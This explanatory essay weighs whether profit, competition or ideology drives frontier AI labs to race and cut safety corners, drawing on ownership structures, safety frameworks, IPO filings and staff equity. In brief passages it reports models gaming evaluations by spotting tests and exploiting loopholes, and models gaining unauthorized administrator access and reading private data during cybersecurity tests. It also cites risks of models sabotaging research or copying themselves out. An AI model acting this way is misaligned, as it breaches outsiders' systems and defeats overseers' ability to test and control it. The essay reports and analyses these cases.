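# Does the Profit Motive Drive Racing and Corner-Cutting in Frontier AI?

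## Frontier labs, their owners and what counts as cutting corners

A frontier lab is an organisation that builds, or is trying to build, the most capable general AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. These systems can write, program, do research and work through long tasks with little supervision. Critics accuse the companies that run these labs of racing, which means developing or releasing AI faster than they would if no rival were close. Critics usually also accuse labs in a hurry of cutting corners, which means dropping, shortening or weakening safety work that the labs themselves had judged necessary or had promised to do.

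People who agree that frontier labs race and cut corners disagree about why. Some blame the pressure to sell products and show growth. Others think that wanting to be first, or believing that the right people must get there first, would produce the same hurry in a charity or a government ministry. A third group holds that nobody who seeks a financial return should control the technology. To judge between these views, a reader needs to know who owns the labs, what happens between training a model and selling it, and what the profit motive is supposed to explain.

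### Who owns the labs

The simplest ownership arrangement is for a lab to be a division of a publicly traded company. Alphabet, Google's parent, owns Google DeepMind, and Meta runs its lab in-house. Both companies can fund AI from advertising income. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls the company through special shares that carry most of the votes. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, became a division of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX when SpaceX bought it in February 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). SpaceX sold shares to the public four months later (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*).

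A charity controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since October 2025 that subsidiary has been a public benefit corporation, a company that pledges to balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public good. OpenAI describes the arrangement in *Our structure*. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. At the restructuring, it held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former staff and other investors held the remaining 47%.

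The charity formally controls the company, but two details make that control less clear-cut. Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board; the exception at the outset was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and attends company board meetings without a vote. The Foundation also owns ordinary shares, with a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years, so the body meant to guard the mission gains when the company grows. The old rules capped each investor's profit at 100 times their original holding, and anything above that would have gone back to the nonprofit. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* notes that the new structure has no such cap.

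A public-benefit charter lets directors consider more than shareholders' financial interests. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports an example from the law professor Stavros Gadinis. When Musk bid for Twitter in 2022, he offered far more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth. Refusing would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. Under a public-benefit charter, the directors could have taken that worry into account, but the charter would not have specified how much weight to give it. Experts who spoke to Ortutay think such companies keep wide leeway in deciding whether they are benefiting anyone.

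Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is both a public benefit corporation and a publicly traded company. Its shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) describes the share classes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, and the public holds the other 49.9%. Amazon and Google hold shares that carry no vote in most matters. One more share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in that share, elect a majority of the board.

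The trust cannot appoint that majority on its own. By Ortutay's account, it picks three of the seven directors outright, and the other shareholders, with the founders in the majority, pick three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders will probably control must approve the choice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's listing documents, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic and can, with the employees, overrule the trust. The trust would take over once enough founders had left.

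Other labs rely on money from an owner or investors. DeepSeek, in China, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for its research. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised money from investors on a plan to sell nothing until it had built safe superintelligence.

A lab's form of ownership is a poor guide to how badly it needs sales. OpenAI answers to a charity, yet it was losing money when it filed confidential papers for a stock-market listing in June 2026. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes an analyst who saw few other places where the company could find the capital it needs. A privately owned lab may need no sales at all if its owner is rich and patient.

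### From a trained model to a launch

Developers first train a new model on huge amounts of text and other data, in a long computing run that produces its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. They then train it further so that it follows instructions, handles particular tasks and refuses some requests. At about this point, staff can start using it for their own work, mostly programming and research. Pre-release testing, which checks for dangerous abilities and behaviour before outsiders get access, typically comes near the end. If testers find a problem, engineers add safeguards such as filters or stricter refusals. Managers then decide whether to launch, and monitoring continues afterwards.

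The labs' own staff do most of the testing. Some of it also involves outside bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. A test for biological risk may compare how far novices get on a laboratory problem with and without the model's help. Results sometimes change a launch. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with input from more than 30 countries and international organisations, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons.

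This order matters to the dispute because, by the time the last tests run, the lab has a working model, a computing bill and a sales team waiting for the launch. Any earlier delay also shortens the testing period unless the lab postpones the launch.

Testing can also become less effective without anyone cutting corners. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testing could miss dangerous abilities. A lab that gives its testers as much time as it did last year may therefore learn less about its models.

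People usually judge corner-cutting against a lab's safety framework, its published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them. In a typical framework, the company names a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have certain protections in place before going further. OpenAI uses two levels. A model at the "High" level must have safeguards before release, while one at the "Critical" level needs them even during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

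| Commitment | Companies out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on a released model | 12 |
| Internal or outside oversight of the policy | 12 |
| Procedure for revising the policy | 12 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that aims not to underestimate the model | 7 |

The wording varies more than these counts from METR show. Meta wrote that it would stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. xAI outlined procedures that it "may utilize", which hardly commits it to using them. Most of these commitments were voluntary, though California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

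Under this definition, a lab that promises three weeks of testing and does two has cut a corner, while a lab that promises nothing and tests for an afternoon has not, even though its model may well be riskier. The narrow definition is still useful for studying motives, because when a lab abandons its own judgement, something must have outweighed that judgement. Revisions are harder to classify, since every framework allows them and a company may rewrite a promise because it has learned something or because the promise has become inconvenient.

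METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, lists three risks that arise before a model is released: thieves may steal the weights, employees may secretly misuse a powerful model, and a model used inside the company may pursue unintended goals, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out. Testing just before release can't prevent harm that has already happened. METR describes these risks as externalities, harms that fall on people outside a transaction, so the buyer and seller have little reason to avoid them. It recommends earlier testing, tighter security, monitoring of internal use and more disclosure, and still regards pre-release testing as necessary but not sufficient.

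Much of the racing may also happen in labs' internal use of AI. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails. A lab could rush this work without launching a product any sooner.

### Four explanations for one lost week

Suppose a lab plans to launch a model on 22 March, after three weeks of testing. On 5 March the chief executive moves the launch to 15 March, and the testers lose their last week. The decision could have any of four causes.

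A lab could cut corners because of the profit motive, the aim of earning a financial return for owners, investors or staff who hold shares. For example, the chief executive and most of the senior staff may own stock and expect an extra week of sales to raise its value. They may do this without any request from outside the lab, and the lab may not have a serious rival.

The pressure on a lab could be commercial, with customers, investors, lenders and rival sellers pushing it to release products and show growth. For example, a lab might have enough cash for three years, but a large customer is about to sign with another supplier, and investors want to see the new model before they commit to the next funding round.

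If the lab had no cash, the explanation would be revenue pressure, the part of commercial pressure that comes from needing sales now. The lab would need new subscriptions to cover a computing payment due on 31 March.

Or the cause could be competition itself. Another group will publish a similar model on 18 March, and the researchers want to be first. They may want the credit, or they may think the other group is reckless and should not set the terms for everyone else. Two university departments could behave the same way with no money at stake.

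Real decisions mix these motives, and the same email ("we can't let them beat us") would fit all four. One way to distinguish them is to ask what would give the testers their week back. A large grant with no strings would do so if the lab was struggling to cover its computing bill, but not if staff were thinking of their shares or researchers wanted to be first. For the same reason, proof that a lab moved its launch because of a rival's date is evidence of competition, but it is evidence about profit only if losing to the rival mattered because of the money.

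### What the three positions predict

On the commercial-pressure view, labs hurry because customers, investors and competitors reward speed far more reliably than they reward testing. Private companies would therefore take more care if that pressure eased or if the law made carelessness expensive.

On the prestige-and-belief view, the people who run labs want to be first, or believe the future depends on their getting there before someone worse does. They would bring that drive to any organisation, so a change of owner would not stop them rushing.

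Supporters of the non-commercial-control view argue that owners who seek a financial return will eventually put it ahead of preventing harm to outsiders. They conclude that AI can be made safe only if it is controlled by a state, a public body, workers, a trust or a charity, and only if whoever controls it does not seek a financial return.

Now remove the lab's need for revenue. The predictions depend on whether investors are still waiting for a return.

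| Position | No sales needed, but investors expect a return later | Nobody in control seeks a return |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | Haste eases; some remains if investors push for growth | Haste mostly disappears |
| Prestige and belief | Haste continues | Haste continues |
| Non-commercial control | Haste continues, because the owners still want their return | Safe development becomes possible, though not certain |

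A lab with venture capital and no products is therefore a good test of the commercial-pressure view, at least of any version that emphasizes sales. It cannot distinguish between the other two views, because such a lab would be expected to hurry under either. Distinguishing between them requires a lab, or something like one, whose controllers expect no financial return.

A lab that sells nothing has no product launches to rush, so a clean launch record is little evidence that it is careful. If it is rushing, that would show in how soon it trains its next model, how well it secures the model weights, and how early its staff start relying on a model that hasn't been fully tested.

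## The argument that profit drives the race

Most frontier labs sell products, and money is the most obvious explanation for their hurry. The strongest version of this view applies even if executives aren't greedy. A chief executive might want to test every model for an extra month, but her lab would still owe a computing bill, its investors would have paid a share price that assumes fast growth, and its rivals would sign up its customers during that month. Replacing her with someone equally conscientious probably wouldn't change the launch date.

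Supporters of this view argue that computing costs push a lab to raise capital, which brings growth targets and spending commitments. In their account, these set launch dates, which limit the time for testing. Public financial records support the early steps of this argument well but contain very little about testing.

### From computing bills to launch dates

Training and running frontier models costs more than most labs earn. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that scaling AI will take more than $7 trillion over the next five years, or an average of $1.4 trillion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualized revenue of roughly $120 billion. Google, Meta and other companies will pay part of the $7 trillion, but a lab without a rich parent company has to get most of its money from investors and lenders.

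A lab that raises money sooner can buy computing power sooner. When Anthropic filed confidential listing papers ahead of OpenAI in June 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) described the two as battling for a fundraising edge. The first to list would have an early advantage in securing chips, data centers and staff. Anthropic listed first. It raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

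Investors who put in sums like these expect growth, and Mills reports that the labs' valuations put them under pressure to keep offering better models. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some investors would pay less for Anthropic's shares because it is a public benefit corporation, which publicly commits it to something other than growth. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's listing documents play down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, the need for capital has already affected what Anthropic tells people, though not necessarily what it does.

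Anthropic's financial figures come from its amended securities filing, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks and unnamed sources, which Forlini (2026) collects in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* and Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

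| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | About $50 billion a year, at the rate of late November 2026 |
| Operating loss, latest reported quarter | $567 million | $13.5 billion |
| Available funds | $146.6 billion on 30 September, including a credit line | $130 billion |
| Stock market listing | November 2026 | Planned for 2027 |

Anthropic has also committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that falls due within twelve months, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). If sales stayed at their third-quarter level, the company would bring in $68 billion over a year, and next year's commitments would use up all of it, leaving nothing for salaries. Anthropic has enough in reserve to survive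 that for a while, but not to cover the other $825 billion. It signed those contracts assuming it would keep growing.

In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's computing agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, while its customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. Missing certain payments could put Anthropic in default on other agreements, bring forward its debts and endanger its access to computing power. Buying less in advance also has risks. Anthropic has underestimated its needs before, and Nolan reports that it blames its third-quarter operating loss mainly on computing power bought under short-term contracts, which costs significantly more. The company therefore has good reason to commit early to a lot of capacity and then to fill it with paying customers.

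Labs depend on new models for revenue, and a disappointing one can quickly hurt their finances, as happened to OpenAI in autumn 2026. According to Forlini, OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about the same at the end of November as two months earlier. It was also about 20% below what the company had expected internally, which implies a target of roughly $62 billion. The poor reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2, was at least partly to blame. Meanwhile, Google and Amazon had released models that users liked. OpenAI was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering both the amount and the valuation it was asking for.

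Managers in that position would understandably want to release the next model soon. But OpenAI's trouble was that customers disliked a product, and releasing another too early could make that trouble worse. The episode is good evidence that a lab's access to capital depends on how its last model sold, but weaker evidence that investors reward speed for its own sake.

For a lab of Anthropic's size, the most expensive part of testing a new model is the delay. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came to about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would raise sales by 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, holding it back for a week would cost about $130 million in revenue, far more than the testers' wages for that week.

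### How much time a launch date leaves for tests

The last step in the chain matters most for safety, and company accounts can't establish it. The closest the financial documents come is a warning in Anthropic's filing, which Mills quotes. The company tells investors that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models, and that capabilities may then "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures.

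That is a striking thing for a company to put in writing, but it is weak evidence that anyone shortened a test. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly because shareholders find it harder to sue over a danger that was disclosed. The warning does show that Anthropic sees a possible conflict between its commercial plans and its safety work.

A lab could keep a fixed launch date without cutting testing by starting tests earlier, hiring more testers or releasing the model with fewer features. The date becomes a problem when training runs late and nobody will move the launch. Only the record of particular launches can establish how often that happens, and critics most often cite OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3.

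### What staff and founders stand to gain

So far the pressure has come from outside the people who make the decisions. Shares give those people a stake of their own.

When Anthropic listed, its staff held about 1.8 billion stock options, with an average purchase price of $2.91, and other equity pay equivalent to more than 1.1 billion shares. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, puts the combined value at close to a quarter of a trillion dollars, based on the listing price of $83 a share. The company had about 5,300 employees, and Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, reports that the average employee's holding was worth more than $40 million. Estimates of how many early hires hold at least $100 million range from 400 to 600.

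On these numbers, a 10% fall from the listing price would cost the staff about $24 billion in total. An engineer who thinks a model needs another two weeks of testing could notice that without being especially selfish. The money could affect the launch decision even if nobody mentioned it, if people became a little quicker to accept arguments for launching on time.

The founders have more at stake, though they have promised to keep a smaller share of it. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of the seven holds about 240 million shares. At the listing price, each stake is worth about $20 billion. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each of them with around $4 billion, and another billion would probably change little in the life of someone that rich. But the pledge removes only part of the incentive.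 Someone who plans to give shares to charity still wants them to be worth as much as possible, and may feel better about wanting this than if the money were for themselves.

Anthropic's leaders seem to take seriously the risk that AI workers will put money before mission. In *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (2026), Fore writes that chief executive Dario Amodei has reportedly worried about this, and that the company asks job candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero. OpenAI's staff also own shares in their company.

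These holdings create a large incentive, but that doesn't establish that the incentive has ever changed a launch decision. Someone who owns shares for ten years also has a reason to avoid a disaster that would make them worthless. Shares encourage haste most when the gain from launching is close and easy to see, and any harm is distant or falls on somebody else.

### Harm to people outside the deal

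The argument from externalities is that a company seeking profit, even one with no rivals, will spend too little on protection against harm to outsiders, such as insurance or another week of testing.

Suppose a week's delay costs a lab $130 million but reduces the chance of a serious accident by 0.1 percentage points, and that the accident would do $1 trillion of damage. The delay is then worth $1 billion to society, so the lab should wait. But if the lab expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, the delay is worth $100 million to the lab, which is less than it costs. A manager who correctly weighs only the company's own costs and benefits will therefore launch without waiting.

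A lab would probably pay for only a small part of the harm its AI causes, for three reasons. Some harms are diffuse. If a model helps criminals steal $50 from each of a million people, hardly any of the victims will sue. Other harms are delayed, and may occur after the people who chose the launch date have sold their shares and left. Still others are hard to trace. The victim of a computer break-in, for example, may never learn that the attacker used an AI model, let alone which one.

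Researchers also often lack good evidence about the harms themselves, which makes it hard for courts to charge companies for the damage. Bengio and colleagues write that AI capabilities are improving quickly, while evidence about the risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Even for well-documented abuses such as AI-assisted fraud and blackmail, they found only limited data on how common or severe the harm is.

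A company also can't pay out more than it has, so once an accident is large enough to bankrupt it, further damage costs its owners nothing. Anthropic warns in its filing that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole insurance industry, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

Anthropic's filing also gives a small, real example, in which four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills describes one case in which a model used a password it had found to get administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and read a person's private information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. The people whose systems the models entered presumably hadn't agreed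 to any of this. Because it happened during testing, more testing can also put outsiders at risk.

A prospectus does little to correct any of this because it is meant to protect people who buy shares. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing covers the dangers to investors at great length but has little on the dangers to everyone else, and calls for a second kind of prospectus for the public.

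In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) accepts that a company may have some profit motive to build safe AI if customers demand it or the company fears costly regulation. But he worries that fierce competition distorts the balance of costs and benefits. A lab that waits a week on its own loses sales to the others, though none would lose much ground if they all waited. Each lab may therefore want everybody to slow down and still have good reason not to go first. Researchers have built formal race models around this problem, and in some of them the prize isn't money.

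The externality argument is the most convincing part of the case against profit because it doesn't require bad motives or secret emails. It also points towards a fairly modest remedy. If the law made labs pay for more of the damage they cause, or required the extra week of testing, a profit-seeking company would have a reason to test properly, so someone could accept the argument and still see no need to change who owns the labs.

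### Can a company that loses money be chasing profit?

The usual first objection to this argument is that frontier labs mostly lose money. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion on its operations in a single quarter, which Landymore notes is more than Anthropic has lost on operations in its history. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, according to Forlini.

Anthropic's headline loss is misleading. The Associated Press reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, on revenue of $33.2 billion, but $94 billion of that loss was an accounting charge on the company's financing agreements. Anthropic had borrowed money through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. When the company becomes more valuable, so do the notes, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss. Most of the reported loss therefore came from investors becoming more optimistic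 about Anthropic. Mowshowitz considers the company profitable and points to a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Nolan's third-quarter figures, which show a small operating loss, suggest a business that roughly breaks even.

OpenAI is losing money, but proponents of this argument reply that investors care about expected future profits, because a share is a claim on the company's earnings over many years. Investors will fund heavy losses now if they believe the spending will help the company dominate a huge market later. They will stop if they no longer believe it, which is why two months of flat sales made it harder for OpenAI to raise money even though it still had $130 billion, enough to last nearly three years at this year's rate of spending. OpenAI is therefore under commercial pressure even though it is in no immediate danger of running out of money.

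This reply answers the objection. A company can lose money now while seeking profit later, and one that expects the winner to take most of the market has more reason to hurry than one with a steady income. But the reply is about investors, who don't choose launch dates. Anthropic's founders can outvote the ordinary shareholders, so those shareholders can't order them to go faster. The losses fit a rival explanation equally well. A founder who cared only about being first would spend investors' money just as freely and tell them the same things about future profits.

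### What would count against the view

The commercial explanation risks becoming impossible to refute, because its supporters can blame a lab's haste on its bills when it is short of cash and on its share price when it has plenty. To be worth testing, the explanation has to predict that labs will rush less under some conditions.

Anthropic's listing offers one test of this argument. The $81.3 billion it raised, added to the funds it had in September, comes to almost $228 billion before any spending since then. If a shortage of money hurried its launches, its testing periods should now get longer, or at least longer than OpenAI's. If Anthropic continues exactly as before, a need for sales can't be the main cause. Supporters of the argument could still point to investors' hopes for growth, but they would then have to explain why founders with a majority of the votes and years of funding gave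 in to investors.

Documents from inside the labs could also count against the argument that profit drives the race. One email about beating a rival's release date would prove little, since people don't always write down what everyone already knows. Many such emails that never mentioned customers, funding or the share price, from a lab with no urgent need for money, would seriously weaken the argument.

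The strongest evidence against this argument would be a charity or state laboratory that dropped its safety work as readily as a company under the same competition. In that case, profit might still make companies rush more, but removing it wouldn't be enough to stop the race.

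## The argument that prestige and belief drive the race

The main reason to think that frontier labs would race under any owner is that every owner would have to hire from the same small pool of researchers and managers. Most of the people a charity or a ministry hired would already care a great deal about when advanced AI arrives and who builds it, because people who find the goal dull or impossible rarely apply. They and their director would bring their ambitions with them. The argument doesn't require founders to be vain or fanatical, and its supporters can accept that companies also want money.

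People may race because they want credit, faster cures, AI in safer hands or a personal victory. People with different motives would slow down under different conditions, so evidence for one motive isn't evidence for the others.

### The wish to be first

Scientists give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever publishes first. A team that finishes a week later may get almost none, so competing teams have a reason to hurry.

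The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen writes in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that wealth and fame are fine as far as they go, but that "the satisfaction of building something new" is more fulfilling and lasts longer. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of OpenAI, found a similar motive among researchers. In an Analyse Asia interview, *The AI Industry Is Building Modern Empires with Karen Hao*, she describes many of the keenest AI builders as people who grew up on science fiction and want to help make it real.

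Her example of a scientist who didn't choose his job for the money is Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI couldn't match Google's salaries when it began, so it attracted recruits with its sense of mission, and Sutskever was its first major hire.

Sutskever's choice is good evidence that a leading researcher will put a project ahead of pay, but a person can do that and still be patient. The wish to be first should also speed up training and announcements more than it shortens the tests before a launch, because a researcher can get credit by publishing a result while testing is still under way.

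### The belief that delay costs lives

Andreessen's manifesto is the best-known statement of accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He thinks AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. He therefore writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls deaths that AI would have prevented had it been built a form of murder. According to *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Hao's book, a related online movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began largely as a joke mocking people who worry about AI. Its followers came to treat the fastest possible progress as a moral duty.

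Suppose, using invented numbers, that advanced AI will eventually prevent 10 million deaths a year. If a week of extra testing delays that by a week, about 190,000 more people die. If the extra week also cuts the chance of a serious accident by 0.1 percentage points, the delay saves lives on balance only if the accident would kill more than about 190 million people. Someone who believed these figures and expected a less deadly accident would launch on time whether they worked at a company, a charity or a ministry.

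The argument is weak because it assumes that delaying one model by a week delays the cures by a week. Doctors would still have to run clinical trials, and researchers could use the previous model or a rival's in the meantime. If the cures were delayed by only a hundredth of a week, the estimated death toll would fall to about 1,900. Fortune (2023), criticizing the manifesto, asked whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen thought about the lives that AI could theoretically end.

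A person can also believe that AI will bring vast benefits without wanting to rush it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. He says that not building AI would deprive people of such cures but that building it too fast is "reckless", and he argues for slowing down. Amodei and Andreessen disagree much more about the danger than about the benefits. Belief in vast benefits therefore leads to haste only in people who also think the risks are small or that testing does little to reduce them.

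Andreessen isn't a clear example of a motive other than profit, either. Much of the manifesto praises markets, and he argues that inventors keep only about 2% of the value they create. He may well believe what he writes, but he also stands to gain if others believe it. Fortune (2024) reported that his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, was among the investors when Elon Musk's xAI raised $6 billion in 2024.

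### "Better us than them"

Anthropic gives a different reason for working at the frontier. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, calls the company's position a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about it.

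The bet depends on three claims: somebody else is about to build the technology anyway, the lab that joins is more careful than the labs it displaces, and the good it does by joining outweighs the harm of adding another fast competitor. A founder can partly check the first claim by looking at rivals' progress, but has an obvious reason to overestimate how careful their own lab will be.

The third claim is the hardest to assess, and Amodei acknowledges the difficulty. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can pull others towards better practices more forcefully, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He denies that his "race to the top" means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. It is supposed to work through imitation. He asks job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they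 turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few people have done so.

When several groups reason this way, they can't all be the safest developer, yet each new lab founded on this reasoning gives the others another rival to worry about. According to Hao, Musk and Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, set up OpenAI as a nonprofit because Musk in particular disliked Google's dominance of AI. Amodei and other OpenAI executives then left to start Anthropic, partly because they thought Altman didn't take the possibility of catastrophe seriously enough. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar case for Meta in an August 2026 essay, warning that if other labs lead, power will shift from individuals to large institutions (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

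A race driven by prestige or belief needs no profit motive at the start, but it soon needs money. Askell and Carlsmith write that commercial success is central to Anthropic's mission because it pays for frontier research and gives the company influence over policy and industry norms. A founder who only wants to keep AI out of worse hands must still buy chips, and so ends up with the same investors and computing bills as a founder who wants to be rich. Belief may explain why such a lab entered the race while commercial pressure explains much of its speed. Askell and Carlsmith partly concede this when they say that a wiser civilization would develop AI with more caution and "less commercial pressure".

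### Power and personal rivalry

Founders seldom say they want power, though Altman came close in 2013. Reflecting on a saying that the most successful people build religions, he wrote on his blog that the best way to build a religion is to build a company. Hao quotes the passage at the front of her book and discussed it in an interview that The Singju Post transcribed. Altman was a young investor writing about ambition in general, two years before OpenAI existed, so reading the remark as a plan would be a stretch.

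Hao argues that the race is driven "in large part by ego". She points to how many billionaires have their own AI company, each with a story about why theirs is superior. Musk fits this description. He helped found OpenAI as a rival to Google, then started xAI and pledged that its chatbot would be free of what he saw as his competitors' politically correct guardrails.

The split between Amodei and Altman is better documented but harder to classify, because a personal grudge and a principled objection would both have led to the same new company. According to *Gods and Demons*, Amodei objected to Altman's lack of openness about a deal with Microsoft and to his habit of telling people what they wanted to hear, and regarded this as immoral behaviour that could endanger humanity. Private records are more useful than interviews for judging motives, and lawsuits have made public some of the OpenAI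 founders' emails and diaries from before OpenAI had anything to sell.

### Zuckerberg's couple of hundred billion dollars

In September 2025, Zuckerberg said on the podcast *Access* that AI might well be a bubble and that Meta should spend heavily anyway. Molla, in *Zuckerberg*, quotes him as saying that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side", meaning the risk of building too slowly. Meta had committed to spending at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028. Its chief financial officer said this included all the company's American data centers and domestic operations, so the figure covers more than AI (Fortune, 2025).

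Most chief executives couldn't talk like this for long. If shareholders thought the spending was foolish, they could vote out the directors, and the new directors could replace the chief executive. Founder voting control removes that threat. In a company with 1,000 shares, for example, the founder might own 150 that carry ten votes each, while the public owns 850 that carry one. The founder has 1,500 votes out of 2,350, or 64%, with only 15% of the company's value. If $200 billion of spending turns out to be worthless, he bears $30 billion of the loss and the other shareholders bear $170 billion, but they can't outvote him.

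Investors can still sell their shares, and a falling share price makes it more expensive to pay staff in stock or raise new capital, so the founder isn't entirely free of them. A founder is most protected at a company like Meta, which has a large advertising income, and much less protected at a lab that needs a new funding round every year.

Voting control makes a founder's own motives matter more, whatever they are. It would equally protect a founder who chose to wait, so Zuckerberg's remarks look like strong support for the prestige-and-belief view.

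Zuckerberg's stated reason was partly commercial, though. Briefly's *Mark Zuckerberg says he'd rather risk 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'* quotes him at greater length, worrying that a slow company would be out of position on the technology that enables the most new products, innovation and "value creation". An owner who expects an enormous market can rationally risk $200 billion to avoid missing it. The remarks show that Zuckerberg would accept a huge loss to avoid being late, but not that he would do so if there were nothing to earn. They also concern data centers, so they aren't evidence about safety tests.

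### Critics who blame ideology

Hao attributes much of the AI industry's behavior to a quasi-religious belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a still theoretical AI system with abilities like a human's. In her view, profit also matters but can't explain the industry's behavior alone, because "the business logic is not 100% sound". She compares AI companies to empires, which take resources and labor from others and justify it with a mission.

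Some believers expect AGI to bring disaster and others expect paradise, and people in the industry call them Doomers and Boomers. *Gods and Demons* traces many Doomers to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. They often multiply the probability of an outcome by its value, so a small chance of human extinction can outweigh almost anything else. Hao argues that both camps preach "from the same bible", because each treats AGI as nearly inevitable and wants its own people in charge of it.

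Hao's evidence comes from years of reporting, including interviews with OpenAI's leaders, scientists and junior staff, so she is a good witness to what people in the labs believe. She is less able to say what they would have done without investors. The argument from unsound business logic is weaker than it looks, because people who want profit also make bad bets. In her account of OpenAI, money also played a part. OpenAI recruited some staff to a nonprofit and others to a business, and the two groups fought over whether to release technology faster or slower. Hao says the board members who dismissed Altman in November 2023 leaned towards the Doomers, but that senior staff had also told them he was manipulative and untrustworthy.

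The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres make a stronger claim in a 2024 paper. They trace the race to a group of overlapping movements that they call TESCREAL, after transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements share a hope that technology will let humans or their successors surpass human limits and spread through space. Torres explains in *TESCREAL* that this hope would lead to a race because believers think utopia is probably impossible without AGI, and that humanity must therefore build it as quickly as possible while making sure that its builders can control it.

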